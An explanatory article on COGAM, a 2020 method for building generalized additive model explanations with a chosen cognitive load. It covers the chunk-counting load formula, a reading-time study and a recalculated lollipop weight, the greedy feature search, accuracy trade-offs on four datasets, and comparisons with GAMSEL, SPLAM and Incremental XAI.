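# COGAM: Measuring and Reducing the Mental Effort of Reading Machine Learning Explanations

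## What COGAM is and the two kinds of explanation it combines

COGAM, short for Cognitive-GAM, is a method for building machine learning models whose charts people can read with a chosen amount of mental effort. Ashraf Abdul, Christian von der Weth, Mohan Kankanhalli and Brian Y. Lim, computer scientists at the National University of Singapore, presented it in 2020 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to show people how a model arrives at its predictions. *COGAM* starts from two familiar ways of drawing a model, one quick to read but often inaccurate, the other more accurate but tiring. It then looks for mixtures of the two and estimates how much effort each demands, so that a developer can see how much accuracy a simpler chart would lose before choosing it.

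### Bars and curves

Suppose a model predicts house prices, which COGAM's developers also used in their tests on readers. Its input variables, called features, might include the number of bathrooms and the living area. A linear model gives each feature a fixed weight, multiplies the feature's value by that weight and adds up the results. In an example from *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024), the weight for bathrooms is $17,000, so three bathrooms add $51,000 to the predicted price. With an invented weight of $900 per square metre of living area and an invented starting amount of $100,000, the predicted price of a 150-square-metre house with three bathrooms is $286,000.

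A sparse linear model keeps only the few most important features. Designers usually draw it as a bar chart with one bar per feature, so a reader can quickly see which features matter. Its weakness is that it treats each feature's effect as a straight line. If the weight for floor area is $900 per square metre, an extra square metre adds $900 to the predicted price of a cottage or a mansion. If buyers pay much more for extra space in a large house than in a small one, no single weight is right for both.

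Generalized additive models, or GAMs, replace the weights with curves. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, introduced them as an extension of the standard regression models of the time. Abdul and colleagues write the model as

g(E(Y)) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here Y is the outcome, in this case the price, and E(Y) is its expected value, the average price of houses with the given features. The intercept f₀ is the starting amount. Each xᵢ is the value of one feature, and fᵢ is that feature's shape function, a curve that converts the value into an amount to add or subtract. Σ is the sum of these amounts over all the features. The link function g matters when the outcome has limits. For a yes-or-no outcome, g usually converts the probability to log-odds, which can take any value, so the sum on the right never produces a probability above one. For a price, g can leave the number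 unchanged.

In the running example, suppose the living-area curve gives $80,000 for 100 square metres, $110,000 for 150 and $260,000 for 250. The first 50 extra square metres then add $30,000, and the next 100 add $150,000. The linear model would add $45,000 and $90,000 instead, which is too much for the first step and far too little for the second.

Hastie and Tibshirani fit such a curve by taking, for each living area, the houses of similar size and fitting a short straight line through them. If the window of sizes is narrow, the curve follows random variation in the data. Widening the window smooths the curve, until a window that includes all the houses gives the straight line of ordinary regression. A straight line is therefore a curve smoothed as far as possible. Hastie and Tibshirani also noted that an analyst can force a linear fit on some features while letting others curve, an option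 COGAM uses heavily.

Developers draw a GAM as a grid of line graphs, one for each shape function. Because no curve depends on any other feature, a person can read each graph by itself. This also limits the model, since an extra bathroom must add the same amount to the prediction for a cottage as for a mansion. A full GAM still has a graph for every feature, so a reader would have 12 graphs to read for the housing data in COGAM's reader study.

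### Why the number of features is a poor guide to effort

Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task demands. In COGAM, the task is reading a charted explanation well enough to remember it. Educational psychologists divide cognitive load into components, which *Bridging Educational Theories of Cognitive Load to Visualization Design and Evaluation* (Cabouat, Ciccione and colleagues, 2025) applies to charts. Intrinsic load comes from the material and depends on how many pieces a learner must hold together at once, given what the learner already knows. Extraneous load comes from how a designer presents the material, and germane load is the effort that goes into learning itself. COGAM saves effort in two ways and counts both savings in one total. Drawing a straight relationship as a bar instead of a line graph does not change the material, so any saving is in extraneous load. Flattening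 a curve or dropping a feature gives the reader less to learn, which reduces intrinsic load.

The most common way to lighten an explanation, as Bo and colleagues note, is to show fewer features. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence for this approach. It reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Participants saw either two or eight features, with the model's weights visible or hidden, and the predictions were the same throughout. People who saw two features with visible weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. Contrary to expectation, they followed the model's good predictions no more closely than the rest, and in most of the experiments visible weights made people worse at catching its large mistakes.

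All of those models were linear, so the reader had one number to read for each feature. Curves vary in how much there is to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading GAM line graphs, using 144 graphs without labels. Every graph showed one feature, so a feature count would have given all 144 the same score. The number of peaks and troughs in the curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in the ratings. That figure is somewhat inflated because Kruschel and colleagues averaged the ratings of at least 12 people for each graph, which evened out the differences between readers. The study also relied on self-reported effort and didn't test what people had understood. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat a gentle slope and a jagged line as equally demanding.

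A developer who deletes features to reach a target number may also remove useful information and keep the curve that is hardest to read. Abdul and colleagues argue that one curved graph may hold more information than several weights and be no harder to read. Researchers typically leave the target to application developers, who have no obvious way to tell whether five features or eight will suit their users.

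The habit persists even in work close to COGAM's. In *Genetic Generalized Additive Models*, Shankar and Cohen (2026) search automatically for good GAMs of Californian house prices, in which each of eight features is either left out or modelled with a straight line or a curve. Their complexity score weights the average width of the uncertainty bands around the terms at 70% and the share of features in use at 30%. Neither part counts bends, so straightening a curve with five turns leaves the second part unchanged and lowers the first only if the bands also narrow.

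### The hybrid chart

COGAM treats the bar chart and the grid of curves as two ends of a range. It starts from a GAM, smooths the curves, turns some of them into straight lines and removes the weakest features. It searches over many candidate models to choose the treatment for each feature. The remaining features appear in a single display, with line graphs for the curved ones at the top and one shared chart for the straight ones underneath. In the shared chart, each feature is a lollipop, a thin bar ending in a dot whose position shows the feature's weight. In the running example, living area would keep its curve, bathrooms would become a lollipop at $17,000, and distance from the nearest school would be removed if it barely improved the predictions.

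The lollipop chart saves space by replacing several line graphs. The hybrid may also need fewer features than a sparse linear model, because one well-chosen curve can replace more than one bar.

Each lollipop in the lower chart shows a feature's weight, w. Bar charts of linear models often show the feature's contribution instead, which is w multiplied by the feature's value, x. With a weight of $17,000 for bathrooms, Bo and colleagues' house with 1.75 bathrooms (American listings count partial ones) gets about $30,000 from them, and a house with three gets $51,000. Bo and colleagues consider contributions hard to keep track of because they change with every house. The weight stays the same, so a chart of weights is a global explanation, which holds for every case and has to be learned only once. The line graphs are also global, because each covers the whole range of its feature. If Abdul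 and colleagues had drawn contributions in the lower chart, half of the display would have described one house and the other half all houses.

They also gave every lollipop a dot of the same size, so that readers would be less likely to mistake the bar for an amount contributed. This design leaves readers to multiply each weight by the feature's value themselves, and it can mislead them about importance. In the linear model above, the weight for bathrooms ($17,000) is much larger than the weight for living area ($900), yet the 150-square-metre house gets $135,000 from its area and $51,000 from its three bathrooms. Abdul and colleagues describe a feature with a larger weight as more influential, and add that its contribution depends on the feature's value. Because of that dependence, weight is a poor guide to influence unless the features have comparable scales. Bo and colleagues later used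 a table that shows the value, the weight and their product side by side, so readers don't have to do the multiplication.

### Accuracy and faithfulness

Accuracy is how well a model's predictions match the true values, which here are real house prices. Abdul and colleagues measure it as R² on data held out from training. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average price for every house. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the separate model it explains. Suppose an opaque neural network predicts $340,000 for a house that sells for $300,000. A simple explanatory model that predicts $338,000 is faithful to the network but inaccurate, while one that predicts $305,000 is close to the sale price but unfaithful to the network.

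Much of explainable AI aims for explanations that are faithful to the model they explain. Bo and colleagues use a complex model for the predictions and fit a simple linear model, which they call a surrogate, to its outputs rather than to the true prices. COGAM, as its developers tested it, learns from the true prices and makes the predictions itself, so its chart shows the predicting model directly and there is no second model to misrepresent. When the search removes a feature or straightens a curve, the model predicts somewhat less well, but the chart still describes it completely.

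The published trade-off is therefore between accuracy and cognitive load. A developer could fit a COGAM to a neural network's outputs and use it as a surrogate, but Abdul and colleagues did not test this use, and their R² values do not measure how much of a network's behaviour a low-effort chart would miss. This is easy to overlook because they first define faithfulness as accuracy with respect to the prediction model, but later allow it to be measured against either the predictor or the ground truth.

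### Lim's problem and the three-step programme

Lim, who leads the NUS Ubicomp Lab, described the motivation in an interview with his university, NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI* (2020). He said that a simple explanation such as a bar chart is easy to understand but lacks detail, while a large set of line charts whose curves keep changing direction is more accurate but "overly tedious for people to read." He wanted to avoid simplifying too much or too little, and thought the right amount would differ between uses. Someone receiving song recommendations may be content with a rough, easy explanation, while a doctor weighing a medical decision may accept more effort for more accuracy. Two years later, in NUS Computing's *Explainable AI gets more human-centric* (2022), he still complained that many of the field's techniques are too technical for people to understand.

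Abdul and colleagues present COGAM as an example of a general research method in which researchers model a human factor mathematically, simulate the effects of designing for it, and then test the designs with people. For COGAM, they modeled cognitive load as a weighted count of visual chunks, the pieces into which a reader divides a chart. They then computed load and accuracy for many candidate models on four datasets and ran two online studies. They suggest the same steps could be used for other qualities of an explanation, such as how plausible or memorable it is.

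The method is attractive because a developer can compare hundreds of charts before recruiting any readers. But every step after the first depends on the formula being a fair proxy for human effort, and COGAM's developers based theirs on published psychology research on graph reading. In later work from Lim's group, *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) started by observing people, asking 24 students to think aloud as they used explanations. They identified seven reasoning strategies, built a computer model of a reader who chooses among them, and compared it with the answers of 340 participants. The model covers linear weights and decision rules but not yet the curves of a GAM, which they leave to future work.

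## How COGAM counts the mental effort of reading a chart

The psychology behind COGAM's formula comes from experiments in which people read one line graph at a time. Carswell, Emery and Lonon (1993), in *Stimulus complexity and information integration in the spontaneous interpretations of line graphs*, let people study each graph for as long as they liked, then asked them to write down what it meant. The graphs varied in symmetry, number of data points, how far the line departed from straight, and number of trend reversals, where a rising line starts to fall or a falling one starts to rise. In both experiments, the number of reversals affected study time most. People also described more local details when a graph had many reversals, and wrote more about the overall pattern when the line was symmetrical or straight.

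According to Harold, Coventry and colleagues (2015) in *Making Sense of Time-Series Data*, Carswell and colleagues hypothesized that readers mentally group each unbroken run in one direction into a single chunk. A line that rises, falls and rises again has three chunks, and a reader who wants the overall trend has to join them together. Harold and colleagues found that people often don't. In a small pilot, they showed 12 students a graph of northern spring snow cover from 1922 to 2012, which declines over the period but fluctuates from year to year. Only five mentioned the overall decline. Forgetting can't explain this, because the graph stayed on the screen while the students described it.

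### The formula

Abdul and colleagues made the chunk their unit of cognitive load. A curve costs one visual chunk more than it has turning points, meaning the peaks and troughs where it changes direction. A curve with three turning points costs four chunks. A straight relationship costs α chunks as a line graph and β chunks as a lollipop bar. The total cognitive load, CL, is a weighted sum:

CL ∝ (chunks in all the curves) + α × (straight line graphs) + β × (lollipop bars)

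The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the score has no unit and is used to compare charts. A feature that the chart leaves out adds nothing to the score. Abdul and colleagues also assume that finding a feature in the display takes no attention.

The formula goes beyond the 1993 experiments by adding up chunks across many graphs, where Carswell and colleagues showed one line at a time, and by putting bars and lines on the same scale. It is also cruder than the research it draws on, because it counts only reversals in trend. Abdul and colleagues cite evidence that slow changes in trend lengthen reading too, though less than reversals do. In the house-price example, the living-area curve gets much steeper for large houses but never turns down, so it counts as one chunk, the same as a curve that barely bends. The formula also has no term for the uncertainty bands that many GAM charts include,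 although Abdul and colleagues expect them to add to the load.

### Timing the readers

To estimate α and β, Abdul and colleagues measured how long people took to read and memorize a chart. Reading time is more objective than a rating of effort, and an online study can record it without the equipment needed to measure skin conductance or brain activity. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 305 of the 1,318 who attempted the survey passed a chart-reading test. Each of them saw one chart explaining a model of Boston house prices. Participants knew the chart would disappear before the next questions, and they clicked a button when they had finished studying it.

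The study used 27 charts, each with 4, 8 or 12 features. In each chart, 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the features were curves, and the rest were drawn either all as straight line graphs or all as lollipops. These options give 30 combinations, but three are duplicates because charts with only curves have no other features to draw. On average, about 11 people read each chart.

Abdul and colleagues then fitted this equation to the logarithm of reading time:

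log(time) = 0.385 × (curved graphs) − 0.073 × (chunks) + 0.071 × (straight line graphs) + 0.049 × (lollipops) + other terms

The other terms are a constant, the reader's age and how accurately the reader recalled the chart. Recall matters because someone who skims will finish sooner and probably remember less. All four coefficients differed significantly from zero. The equation accounted for about a third of the variation in log reading time (R² = 0.34). Much of the rest may reflect differences between people that are unrelated to the chart. The equation would therefore be a poor guide to how long any one person will take, but a developer choosing a chart for a large audience mainly needs the averages to be right.

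The model predicts the logarithm of reading time, so each coefficient is roughly a percentage change in reading time. If the logarithm is natural, one more lollipop adds about 5% and one more straight line graph about 7%. These percentages compound, so a lollipop adds more seconds to a chart that already takes longer to read.

### A mistake in the published weights

The load formula has no separate term for the number of curved graphs, so Abdul and colleagues had to merge the first two terms of the equation. They could do this because the number of chunks per curve hardly varied in their charts. They estimated 0.293 curved graphs per chunk, or about 3.4 chunks per curve. Each chunk therefore carries 0.293 of the cost of a graph, and its combined cost is

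0.385 × 0.293 − 0.073 ≈ 0.04

The paper prints the chunk coefficient as 0.039 and, in the same equation, the lollipop coefficient as 0.048 instead of 0.049. These differences are trivial. The next step is to divide the other coefficients by the chunk coefficient. For a straight line graph, 0.071 divided by 0.039 is 1.82, which agrees with the published α of 1.83. For a lollipop, 0.048 divided by 0.039 is 1.23, but the published β is 0.686.

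The published figure is very close to the mental effort for a lollipop divided by that for a straight line graph (0.049 / 0.071 = 0.69), so Abdul and colleagues most likely divided by the wrong number. The 1.23 is recalculated from their printed coefficients and does not appear in their paper.

The choice of β changes how charts compare. For example, it affects how a hybrid chart with four lollipops and two curves that have seven chunks in total compares with a plain chart of eight lollipops.

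| | With the published β | With the recalculated β |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one lollipop, in chunks | 0.686 | 1.23 |
| Two curves (7 chunks) and four lollipops | 9.7 | 11.9 |
| Eight lollipops | 5.5 | 9.8 |

The hybrid has almost 1.8 times the load of the plain chart with the published β, and about 1.2 times with the recalculated one. The difference in reading time is smaller still because the score tracks the logarithm of reading time. The merged coefficients imply that the hybrid takes about 8% longer to read. The published β therefore gives charts with many bars a lower load than the timings suggest, which most favors the sparse linear model because its chart is all bars.

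After the correction, a lollipop still takes fewer chunks to read than a straight line graph (1.23 against 1.82), which supports one of Abdul and colleagues' design decisions, to draw straight relationships as lollipops. They report that both values differ from zero but give no test of whether they differ from each other.

The corrected weights also give a straight line a higher score than a curve that rises all the way. The curve counts as one chunk, while the straight line counts as 1.23 chunks when drawn as a lollipop and 1.82 when drawn as a line graph. It seems unlikely that people find the straight line graph almost twice as demanding as the curve.

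### Why more chunks went with shorter reading

This odd result comes from the way the formula divides the mental effort of reading a graph among its chunks. In the original equation, the coefficient for chunks is negative, so with the number of graphs held fixed, each additional chunk was associated with about 7% less reading time. Carswell and colleagues found the opposite for reversals. A chunk has a positive value in COGAM only because that value includes a share of its graph's 0.385.

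Abdul and colleagues noticed that a chunk in a curve takes less effort to read than a straight line graph, and suggested that readers process several chunks in a batch. The 1993 experiments offer a loose precedent. When Carswell and colleagues added data points to a graph, people wrote more about the overall pattern, perhaps because they could no longer hold the individual points in working memory. Batching could explain why an extra chunk adds little effort, but it doesn't easily explain why one would save time. Some readers may have given up on the most jagged curves and moved on, although the adjustment for recall should remove part of that effect.

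A more mundane explanation is that the study couldn't separate the effect of curved graphs from the effect of chunks. The number of chunks per curve hardly varied, so charts with more curved graphs also had more chunks, and a regression can't reliably distinguish the effects of two quantities that rise together. The coefficients are implausible when applied to single curves. A curve with one chunk would count for 0.312 (0.385 minus 0.073), more than four times as much as a straight line graph, and adding a curve with six chunks would shorten the reading time.

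The estimated combined effect of a typical curve is more believable. With 3.4 chunks, it comes to about 0.136, or 15% more reading time, compared with 7% for a straight line graph and 5% for a lollipop. The study therefore gives reasonable support to replacing a typical curve with a lollipop or removing it. It did not confirm that smoothing a curve without replacing it saves reading time. COGAM makes both kinds of change and counts both as reducing mental effort. To test smoothing, researchers would have to show different readers the same features with different numbers of turns in the curves.

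### Whether every turn costs the same

Kruschel and colleagues used much more varied curves. They chose their 144 graphs from a pool of 1,120, at even intervals along 14 measures of shape. They then tested how well five of those measures predicted people's ratings of mental effort. On the raw counts, visual chunks explained 69.1% of the variation in average ratings and turning points explained 73.2%. After they took logarithms, the figures rose to 85.7% and 86.4%.

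These percentages are far higher than COGAM's 34%, but Kruschel and colleagues predicted averaged ratings, while Abdul and colleagues predicted how long each individual took. Choosing graphs spread evenly from simple to jagged also tends to raise the percentage.

The best formula from the ratings was

rated effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + turning points)

on a scale from 1 to 9. Kruschel and colleagues took the slight advantage of turning points as a challenge to the use of visual chunks. But for a smooth curve, one plus the number of turning points is exactly COGAM's chunk count, so their best formula is based on the logarithm of that count. They added one to every measure before taking its logarithm, which means that the chunk count, which already includes the extra one, received it twice.

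The two measures differed more on a test where people chose the more demanding of two graphs. The turning-point model agreed with 75.4% of their choices and the chunk model with 70.6%. The models also gave both graphs the same score on different shares of the pairs, so the software can't have counted chunks as turning points plus one on every graph. Some of the GAMs produced step-shaped curves, and it isn't obvious where a chunk should begin or end on a flat stretch.

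The logarithm in the ratings formula is a bigger challenge to COGAM than the choice between chunks and turning points. COGAM adds one chunk for every turn, but in the ratings formula the first turn in a curve adds 0.95 points of effort and the twelfth adds 0.11. A search guided by COGAM's score counts removing either turn as the same improvement, although readers would apparently notice the removal of the first far more. The fact that each further turn adds less effort fits the idea that people take in several chunks at once. The rating scale may also explain some of this decline, since a reader who has given a jagged graph an 8 has little room to rate a worse one higher.

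These ratings don't show how COGAM should add up the effort of reading a whole display. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the load of interpreting several features together, so a developer can't use their result to judge whether the twelfth graph in a grid takes as much effort to read as the first. For single graphs, a preliminary analysis of behaviour gives the ratings some support, because more people misread values from the graphs that the formula rated as complex.

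### Other measures of chart complexity

Counting turns also doesn't capture whether they follow a pattern. COGAM counts 11 chunks for both a regular wave with ten turns and an erratic line with ten turns, though a reader could remember the wave as a simple repetition. *At a Glance* (Ryan, Mosca and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure that separates the two, called pixel approximate entropy. It compares short stretches of a line with all the other stretches of the same length and counts how many are similar. It then lengthens the stretches by one pixel and counts how many still match. The more matches a line loses, the higher it scores, so an erratic line scores higher than a regular wave.

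When Ryan and colleagues asked people to pick the most or least complex of eight line charts, their choices tended to follow the entropy score. In another experiment, 52 people saw a chart for a fifth of a second and then tried to pick it out from a pair, and they did worse when the original chart had a higher score. People also seemed to see a given difference more easily between simple charts than between complex ones, which resembles the diminishing effect in Kruschel and colleagues' ratings. But glancing at a chart is very different from studying it until one can remember it, so these results are only indirect evidence about the kind of load COGAM measures. The entropy score also rises when a designer makes the same chart taller, while the number of turning points stays the same.

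The most relevant evidence on whole displays comes from *Eye of the Beholder* (Ellemose and Elmqvist, 2025). The study asked 318 people to rate their first impression of the complexity of charts found online, 640 in all, on a scale from 1 to 10. It then related the average ratings to 32 properties of the charts. Using small multiples, a grid of similar small graphs like the display of a GAM, added about 1.5 points, combining different chart types added 0.8, and each additional data series added 0.04. This suggests that a grid, or a switch from lines to bars, may itself add mental effort, which COGAM's formula doesn't include.

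The evidence for this added effort is weak, however. Ellemose and Elmqvist recorded only whether a chart used small multiples, so their estimate doesn't distinguish 4 panels from 12, and their model explained just 49% of the variation in ratings. People also rated bar charts as simpler than line charts on average (3.36 against 4.38). That agrees with COGAM's lower weight for lollipop charts, but the rated charts came from across the internet and did not show the same data.

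Chu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Visualization Image Complex?*, worked from the pixels instead. They showed 349 people pairs of images drawn from 1,800 charts and other visualizations, asked which of each pair was more complex, and compared the answers with 12 automatic measures. The density of edges, the number of distinct colours and the number of corners contributed most to perceived complexity. General measures of pixel randomness contributed little, and Ellemose and Elmqvist also found such measures to be poor predictors. This favours COGAM's approach of counting things a reader can see. But Chu and colleagues' full set of measures explained only 41% of the variation in perceived complexity, and people spent about four seconds on each pair.

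COGAM's formula also has no term for text, so a chart with clear labels gets the same score as one with cryptic abbreviations. In the two 2025 studies, Chu and colleagues found that moderate amounts of explanatory text made an image seem less complex, and Ellemose and Elmqvist found that an adequate legend or description lowered ratings by about 0.9 points.

Instructions can affect what people notice in a chart. In a second experiment, Harold and colleagues warned some students that short-term fluctuations can hide a long-term trend and advised them to ignore extreme points. All the students then studied line graphs and tried to spot changes in them. Students without the warning were worse at noticing changes in slope than changes in peaks and troughs, while those who had been warned were about equally good at both. COGAM would give each graph the same load for both groups, because its score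 depends only on the lines and bars.

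## How COGAM searches for simpler models, and what accuracy they lose

COGAM smooths a model's curves while fitting them. To fit a GAM for house prices, Abdul and colleagues look for the curves that make this total as small as possible:

Σ (actual price − predicted price)² + λ × Σ ∫ fᵢ″(t)² dt

The first sum runs over the houses in the training data and measures the error. The second sum runs over the features and measures how much their curves bend. The second derivative, fᵢ″, is the rate at which a curve's slope changes. Squaring it makes upward and downward bends count equally, and the integral adds up the bending over the feature's range. For a straight line, the integral is zero because the slope never changes. λ sets how much weight bending gets relative to error.

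In the running example, the slope of the living-area curve rises from $600 to $1,500 per square metre. If the slope rises evenly over 50 square metres, the bending term is (900/50)² × 50, or 16,200. If the same rise takes only 10 square metres, the term is 81,000. Raising λ therefore favors gradual bends, and the curve fits the training data less closely. Up to a point, a looser fit can improve predictions for new houses, because a very flexible curve also follows chance variation in the training data.

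In *Generalized Additive Model Selection*, Chouldechova and Hastie (2015) start from the same objective and explain how it acts on a curve. They split the curve into a straight part and a series of increasingly wavy parts. The penalty leaves the straight part alone and shrinks the waviest parts most, so a higher λ tends to remove turns. Because the straight part remains, smoothing alone never removes a feature, however large λ becomes, and COGAM needs another way to decide which features to drop.

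The bending term does not measure cognitive load. Each version of the living-area curve counts as one visual chunk, although one has five times the penalty of the other.

### Dropping and straightening features

COGAM can drop each feature, straighten it or keep its curve, so 12 features allow 531,441 combinations. To avoid fitting them all, Abdul and colleagues use a greedy search that ranks the features and works down the rankings without reconsidering earlier choices. The search has to fit only about 90 combinations to cover every possible number of dropped, straight and curved features.

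The search uses two rankings. Mutual information measures how much a feature reveals about the outcome, whether the relationship is straight or curved. The linear R² measures how well a straight line through that feature alone predicts the outcome. Here are invented scores for four features:

| Feature | Mutual information with price | Linear R² |
|---|---|---|
| Living area | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Bathrooms | 0.35 | 0.45 |
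| Age of house | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Distance from school | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Suppose the next candidate should have one dropped feature, one straight line and two curves. The search drops distance from school, which has the least mutual information with price. It fits a straight line to the number of bathrooms, which has the highest linear R² of the remaining features. Living area and age get splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. The search then fits all three features together. For a candidate with two straight lines, living area also gets a straight line, and only age keeps its curve.

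As the search drops some features and straightens the curves of others, the remaining curves tend to become more jagged because they compensate for the lost accuracy and begin to fit noise. Removing a feature could then add turns elsewhere and reduce the reader's effort only slightly. To counter this, Abdul and colleagues raise the lowest λ that the search may try, based on the value it selected in the previous step. However, this can prevent a curve from gaining turns it really needs.

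The rankings are quick to compute but crude. Abdul and colleagues treat a high linear R² as a sign of a straight relationship, but R² also depends on how strong the relationship is. If distance from school stayed in the model, the search would straighten its curve last, even if its small effect on price were already perfectly linear. The search could also straighten the curve for a strong feature such as living area early, even if that curve had an important bend. COGAM scores each feature separately, so it may keep two that contain nearly the same information.

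### Choosing a model after the search

COGAM's fitting objective and rankings do not include cognitive load. The search produces a range of models, COGAM computes the load of each with the chunk formula, and a person picks one. No step selects a particular chunk for removal, so the algorithm has less control than suggested by Lim's comment to NUS Computing that measuring load lets developers "choose how many and which chunks to smooth away." Because load is not part of the fitting, a developer who corrects the doubtful weight for lollipops can recompute the load scores without refitting any models.

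Two earlier methods also decide whether to omit each feature, fit it as a straight line or fit it as a curve. Chouldechova and Hastie's method, GAMSEL, adds a penalty that can set a feature's whole effect, or only its curved part, to exactly zero. As the penalty weakens, a feature typically enters the model as a straight line and later becomes a curve. On the Boston housing data, the average number of rooms and the share of residents the dataset classes as lower-status entered early as curves. The pupil-teacher ratio and the crime rate were among the features that entered as straight lines.

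*Sparse Partially Linear Additive Models* (Lou, Bien and colleagues, 2014) introduced a similar method called SPLAM. Both methods make these decisions while fitting all the features together, so they can account for overlap between features, unlike COGAM's separate rankings.

GAMSEL and SPLAM both produce many models at different penalty settings, and their developers then choose one by its predictions on data held back from fitting, although Abdul and colleagues describe the methods as finding one solution with the best accuracy. The important difference from COGAM is that neither uses a measure of reading effort to make the choice. In one test on news articles, SPLAM kept an average of 5,293 of 47,236 word features, only four of them curved. This is a large reduction, but nobody could read a chart of that many features. A developer could count the chunks in every model that GAMSEL produces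 and choose among them as COGAM does. Abdul and colleagues compared their hybrids with GAMSEL in their plots, but they did not test this combination.

Later researchers have also moved away from producing a single model. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) approximates the set of all GAMs whose combined score for error and complexity is close to the best. An expert can then look for one that meets a further requirement, such as a curve that only rises, or check whether a sudden jump appears in most of the good models. This could also help with COGAM's problem, because a developer can remove a turn in a curve with little loss of accuracy if equally accurate models lack it.

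Shankar and Cohen use their complexity score to guide the search. Their genetic algorithm starts with 80 candidate models, then recombines and alters them over 50 generations, favoring those that no other candidate beats on both error and complexity. Averaged over five runs, the compromise model had a complexity score of 0.11, against 0.44 for an ordinary GAM, and its error was about 1.4% higher. Because the complexity score mostly reflects the width of uncertainty bands, the result doesn't show how much reading effort the simpler models would save. The same kind of search could use COGAM's load formula instead, and might find good combinations that the greedy rankings miss.

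### How much accuracy the simpler models lost

Abdul and colleagues ran their search on four datasets: house prices in Boston, house prices in Ames, Iowa, the strength of concrete, and ratings of wine quality. They plotted each model's accuracy and load. For simplicity, they left out categorical features, such as the neighbourhood of a house in Ames. The trade-off between accuracy and load differed considerably between datasets.

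| Dataset | Result |
|---|---|
| Boston housing | Some hybrids matched the GAM's accuracy at about the load of the sparse linear model |
| Wine quality | The same pattern as Boston |
| Concrete strength | Hybrids gave up accuracy as their load fell |
| Ames housing | The sparse linear model was slightly more accurate than the GAM |

On the Boston and wine plots, which show accuracy on the horizontal axis and load on the vertical axis, the models form a reversed "L". Accuracy first improves with almost no increase in load, then load increases with almost no improvement in accuracy. The best choice is at the corner, where Abdul and colleagues picked the Boston model for their reader test.

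Abdul and colleagues suggest that the linear model did better on Ames because many of the features there have straight relationships with price. A GAM can fit straight lines too, but if it gives these features curves, it can fit noise in the training data and predict new houses less well. Lou and colleagues showed the same effect in simulations with 100 features. With 200 training examples, a linear method did best in most of the mixtures they tried, even though many contained curved relationships. With 1,000 examples, SPLAM did best wherever the data contained both straight and curved relationships. The linear model's advantage on Ames may therefore depend partly on how much data the GAM had to learn from.

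Some Ames hybrids also had a lower load than the sparse linear model at similar accuracy, because a few curves replaced a larger number of straight lines.

To guide the choice of a model, Abdul and colleagues marked two regions on each plot. A hybrid in the first region is at least as accurate as the sparse linear model and has no higher load. A hybrid in the second meets the same conditions relative to the GAM. When the GAM is the more accurate of the two baselines, a hybrid in both regions offers the GAM's accuracy at the linear model's load. If no such hybrid exists, they recommend choosing one nearby. On Ames, the second region is easy to reach, since even the sparse linear model, which has no curves, falls within it.

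The boundary of the first region also depends on the weight of a lollipop. The recalculated weight would raise the sparse linear model's load and allow more hybrids to qualify.

A developer who picks the best of many models by their scores on the same held-out data risks overstating the chosen model's accuracy. Its high score may be partly luck, especially on a dataset as small as Boston's, which has 506 districts. Lou and colleagues avoided this by choosing settings on one held-out set and reporting accuracy on another.

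### When adjusting the explanation is useful

Lim argues that explanations should be adjustable because a music listener and a doctor want different amounts of detail. Results on the four datasets suggest that this choice matters more for some problems than for others. On the Boston data, both people would do well with a model at the corner of the "L", since a simpler model would lose accuracy while barely reducing effort, and a more complex one would take more effort to read with little improvement in accuracy. On the concrete data, each reduction in effort also lowers accuracy somewhat, so they would have to choose how much accuracy to give up.

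COGAM leaves that choice to the developer, who has to judge what a group of readers will tolerate. Abdul and colleagues did not test whether music listeners or doctors prefer the models they would get under this argument.

### Teaching an explanation in stages

Four years after COGAM, Bo, Lim and a third researcher proposed a different approach, Incremental XAI. They argued that methods such as COGAM optimize one explanation at a time and neglect people's ability to build up knowledge. They compared Incremental XAI to physics teaching, in which students learn Newton's mechanics before relativity.

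Incremental XAI first gives readers a set of base weights for typical cases, then a few changes for unusual ones. In its house-price example, each additional 1,000 square feet of living area adds $95,000 to the estimated price of a typical house, which has less than 2,500 square feet. For larger houses, the reader adds $120,000 to that weight, for a total of $215,000 per 1,000 square feet. COGAM could show a similar change as a bend in the living-area curve. But Incremental XAI can also give a bathroom a different value in larger houses, which a GAM can't do.

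Bo and colleagues limit what people have to learn by penalizing the size of the changes, which pushes many of them to zero. They compared the result with three other linear explanations, using four features from 21,613 house sales around Seattle. The three were a global explanation, separate models with unrelated weights for typical and large houses, and a local explanation, which fits new weights around each house.

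| Explanation | Average difference from the explained model | Average error against sale prices when used as the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Global | $68,400 | $145,100 |
| Incremental | $53,800 | $139,800 |
| Separate models | $48,500 | $138,100 |
| Local | $32,400 | not reported |

The first column of figures measures faithfulness to a random forest, a complex model that averages many decision trees, and the second measures accuracy against real prices. Incremental XAI's difference from the forest was 21% smaller than the global explanation's, but its error against real prices was only about 4% lower. The forest's own error was $132,500.

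In the main user study, 160 people each learned from one of the four kinds of explanation. They estimated prices for 30 houses, seeing the explanation and the correct answer after each first guess, and later tried to recall the weights. For most weights, recall did not differ significantly between the groups. The exception was the intercept, the fixed amount in every estimate. People who had learned the incremental explanation were on average $456,000 closer to the correct intercept than those who had learned global or local explanations, a large difference for an intercept of about −$1,040,000. They were not significantly closer than people who had learned separate models.

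This only weakly supports the idea that learning in stages makes an explanation easier to remember, because the intercept doesn't show how any feature affects the price. Incremental explanations had a clearer advantage over separate models in speed. People with incremental or global explanations took about 47 seconds per estimate, compared with 56 seconds for the other two groups. When participants had to estimate the forest's predictions without seeing an explanation, the incremental group did about as well as the group with separate models, and both did better than the global group.

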